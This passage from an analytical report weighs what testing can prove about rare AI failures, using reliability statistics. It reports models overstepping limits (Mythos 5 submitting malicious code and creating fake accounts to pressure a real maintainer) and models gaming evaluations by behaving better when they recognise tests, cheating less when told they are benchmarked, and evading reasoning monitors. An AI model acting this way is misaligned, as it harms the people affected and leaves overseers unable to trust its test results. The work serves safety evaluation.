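Assessors also don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the builders were equally likely to have been careful or careless. If they were careful, $p_A$ would be one in 100,000 and $p_B$ would be 0.1%. If they were careless, $p_A$ would be one in 1,000 and $p_B$ would be 10%. The average of the products is 5 in 100,000, about twice the product of the averages.

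An AI model in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) can cause harm only if the model misbehaves and the sandbox has a hole. These events may not be independent, because a capable model may look for a hole. If it misbehaves only after finding one, a 1% chance of a hole can mean a 1% chance of harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges a similar worry about its own tests. It found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

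### How little testing can show about very rare failures

Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

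By the $3/n$ rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 computers running in parallel. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units, but only after total testing time had increased almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an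 error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so tests of the old version are no longer reliable evidence about the new one. This happens with AI models too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model, with some safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. Strictly, any earlier results describe a model that OpenAI did not release.

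Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a short query takes seconds and many copies can work at once, so three million queries are feasible. Judging the answers is harder. An automatic judge with one false alarm in 1,000 would raise 3,000 false alarms over that many queries, and people would have to check them all. Tasks that take a model hours are also much more expensive to repeat.

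### Updating on clean tests

In a third recipe, 1% of runs yield a flawed model that fails on one query in 10,000, and the rest yield models that never fail. Over a billion queries, the expected number of failures is again 1,000. The actual number is 0 with probability 99% and about 100,000 with probability 1%.

Unlike a bad draw from B, this flawed model can easily pass a short test. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that yield a flawed model and $f$ its failure rate. After $n$ clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

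$$\Pr[\text{flawed}\mid n\text{ clean tests}]=\frac{\pi(1-f)^n}{\pi(1-f)^n+1-\pi}.$$

A flawed model passes 10,000 tests with probability 37%, so the chance of holding one falls from 1% to about 0.4%. After 50,000 clean tests it is about 0.007%, and the expected number of failures over a billion queries is down from 1,000 to 7. The same tests do much less if the flaw is rarer, and nothing if the model behaves well whenever someone tests it:

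| Clean tests | Flaw shows once in 10,000 tests | Flaw shows once in a million tests | Flaw never shows in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.0068% | 0.95% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 0.37% | 1% |

The last column doesn't move because a clean result is evidence only if a flawed model would have been less likely to produce it.

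If a flawed model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on those, ten tests provide only as much evidence as one test it doesn't recognise, so it takes 500,000 tests to reduce the chance of a flaw to 0.007%. If one flawed model in ten recognises every test and the other nine recognise none, the chance of a flaw never falls below about 0.1%, and after enough testing almost all of the remaining risk comes from the models that recognise tests.

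Retraining until a model passes the tests makes a hidden flaw more likely. Suppose 50% of training runs produce a model with a visible flaw, 1% a model with a hidden flaw, and 49% a good model. The tests remove the models with visible flaws, so 2% of the models that pass have a hidden one.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026), which ran the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 attempts. All 43 attempts used the same fixed model, so randomness in training cannot explain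 why their outcomes differed.

In AISI's follow-up report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5, all later Anthropic models.

The later models appear to show rapid progress, but their reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models have better values or are better at detecting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, and so on which column of the table applies.

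A clean record can have other causes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might deliver such code where the attack is easier. Asking a model questions is also a poor substitute for watching it work. In replays of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 generally answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It would have passed a test made up of such questions, but it continued attacking in every sample.

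Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, stated in 89% of samples that the results it was getting were fabricated, and tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might be more careful if it believed its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation when they are in real use.

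GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects later versions to be aware of tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. OpenAI had already conceded, in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

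These are mostly correlations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is a blog post that reports a more direct measurement, though its author calls the results very tentative. It compares cheating rates on a task where models often cheat, with and without an opening line that identifies the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but barely changed that of the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. An estimate of Fable 5.2's cheating rate based only on tests that look like tests could therefore be too low by a factor of about five. Those tests would still reveal some cheating, since the rate did not fall to zero.

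Watching a model in actual use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but exposes real people to its failures. A gradual release limits how many failures they face. If the first 1% of a billion queries goes to a small group of users, a flawed model from the third recipe will fail about 1,000 times, and the developer can stop the release before the other 99%. This doesn't help against a flaw that appears only in wide use, or against harm that nobody notices.

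### What more runs would add

Testing models from other training runs provides evidence about the deployed model only by showing how often the recipe produces a flaw. That frequency is the starting probability for the update, here 1%. A few runs can reveal a common flaw. If half of all runs have it, the chance of getting three sound models in a row is only 12.5%. But a few runs reveal almost nothing about a flaw that occurs in 1% of runs.

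Testers can also find errors by comparing separately trained models. When the models disagree on a question with one right answer, testers can tell that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the answer. The developer can then concentrate on those questions. This finds the flaws peculiar to one draw, but not those that the recipe puts into every draw.

A developer could also deploy ten models drawn from recipe B, each answering 100 million queries. The chance that at least one is bad would rise tenfold, to one in 100,000, but one bad model would cause 100 million failures instead of a billion. This is better if society could survive the smaller disaster but not the larger one, and worse if a single bad model is enough to cause irreversible harm.

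Frontier developers rarely have these extra draws. The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested all shared one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and differed only in their safeguards. A second huge training run is expensive, and a company that can afford one has a strong incentive to spend the money on a better recipe, because even a sound duplicate has little commercial value. Repeating only the post-training is cheaper but keeps most of the original model's weak points.

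### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

A developer can argue that a model is safe by pointing to how they made it or to how it behaves. Littlewood and Rushby are sceptical of arguments based on how a system was made. They write that engineers know certain methods improve software on average, but generally know nothing about what those methods contributed to one system, "because the particular can be very different from the average". The two recipes at the start of this section are an extreme case of this difference.

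The best argument for testing the deployed model is that it can settle disagreements about training. Suppose one expert thinks that 1% of training runs yield a model that fails on one query in 10,000, and another thinks that 10% do. After 100,000 tests without a failure, even the second expert's probability that the deployed model is one of these falls to 0.0005%. Neither expert needs a theory of how training works. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, so the tests have to match its actual use, as with Seldonian algorithms.

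The best argument for a guarantee about the training process is that some flaws never show up in tests, so only a better training recipe can lower the 1% chance that the model has one. Privacy is the clearest example, because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether its training was differentially private. For a flaw that shows once in 10,000 queries, a recipe that produces flawed models a tenth as often lowers that chance about as much as 23,000 clean tests.

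Unlike tests, evidence about the process can also support a claim of perfection. Someone who is 99% sure that a simple program is perfect can be at least 99% sure that it will never fail, however many queries it answers. To be as sure about a billion queries based on a limit on the failure rate, they would have to show that the rate is at most about one in 100 billion, which would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

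But a claim about the process needs its own support. Mathematics provides it for differential privacy, and a formal proof might provide it for a simple shutdown circuit. For the character of a large language model, the 1% remains a judgement. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* lists more rigorous use of process evidence among the field's research needs. Testing the product therefore gives much stronger evidence than the process does about flaws that show up reasonably often in realistic tests. Both kinds of evidence are weak for hidden flaws in a large model, and the better protection is to limit what the model can do and keep the ability to withdraw it.

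Developers can measure how well a test detects a flaw by training 100 models with that flaw planted and counting how many the test catches. If it catches 90 and never fails a sound model, the odds that a model has the flaw are ten times lower once it passes, so a 1% chance falls to about 0.1%. The catch rate may not hold for natural flaws, which may be harder to find than planted ones.
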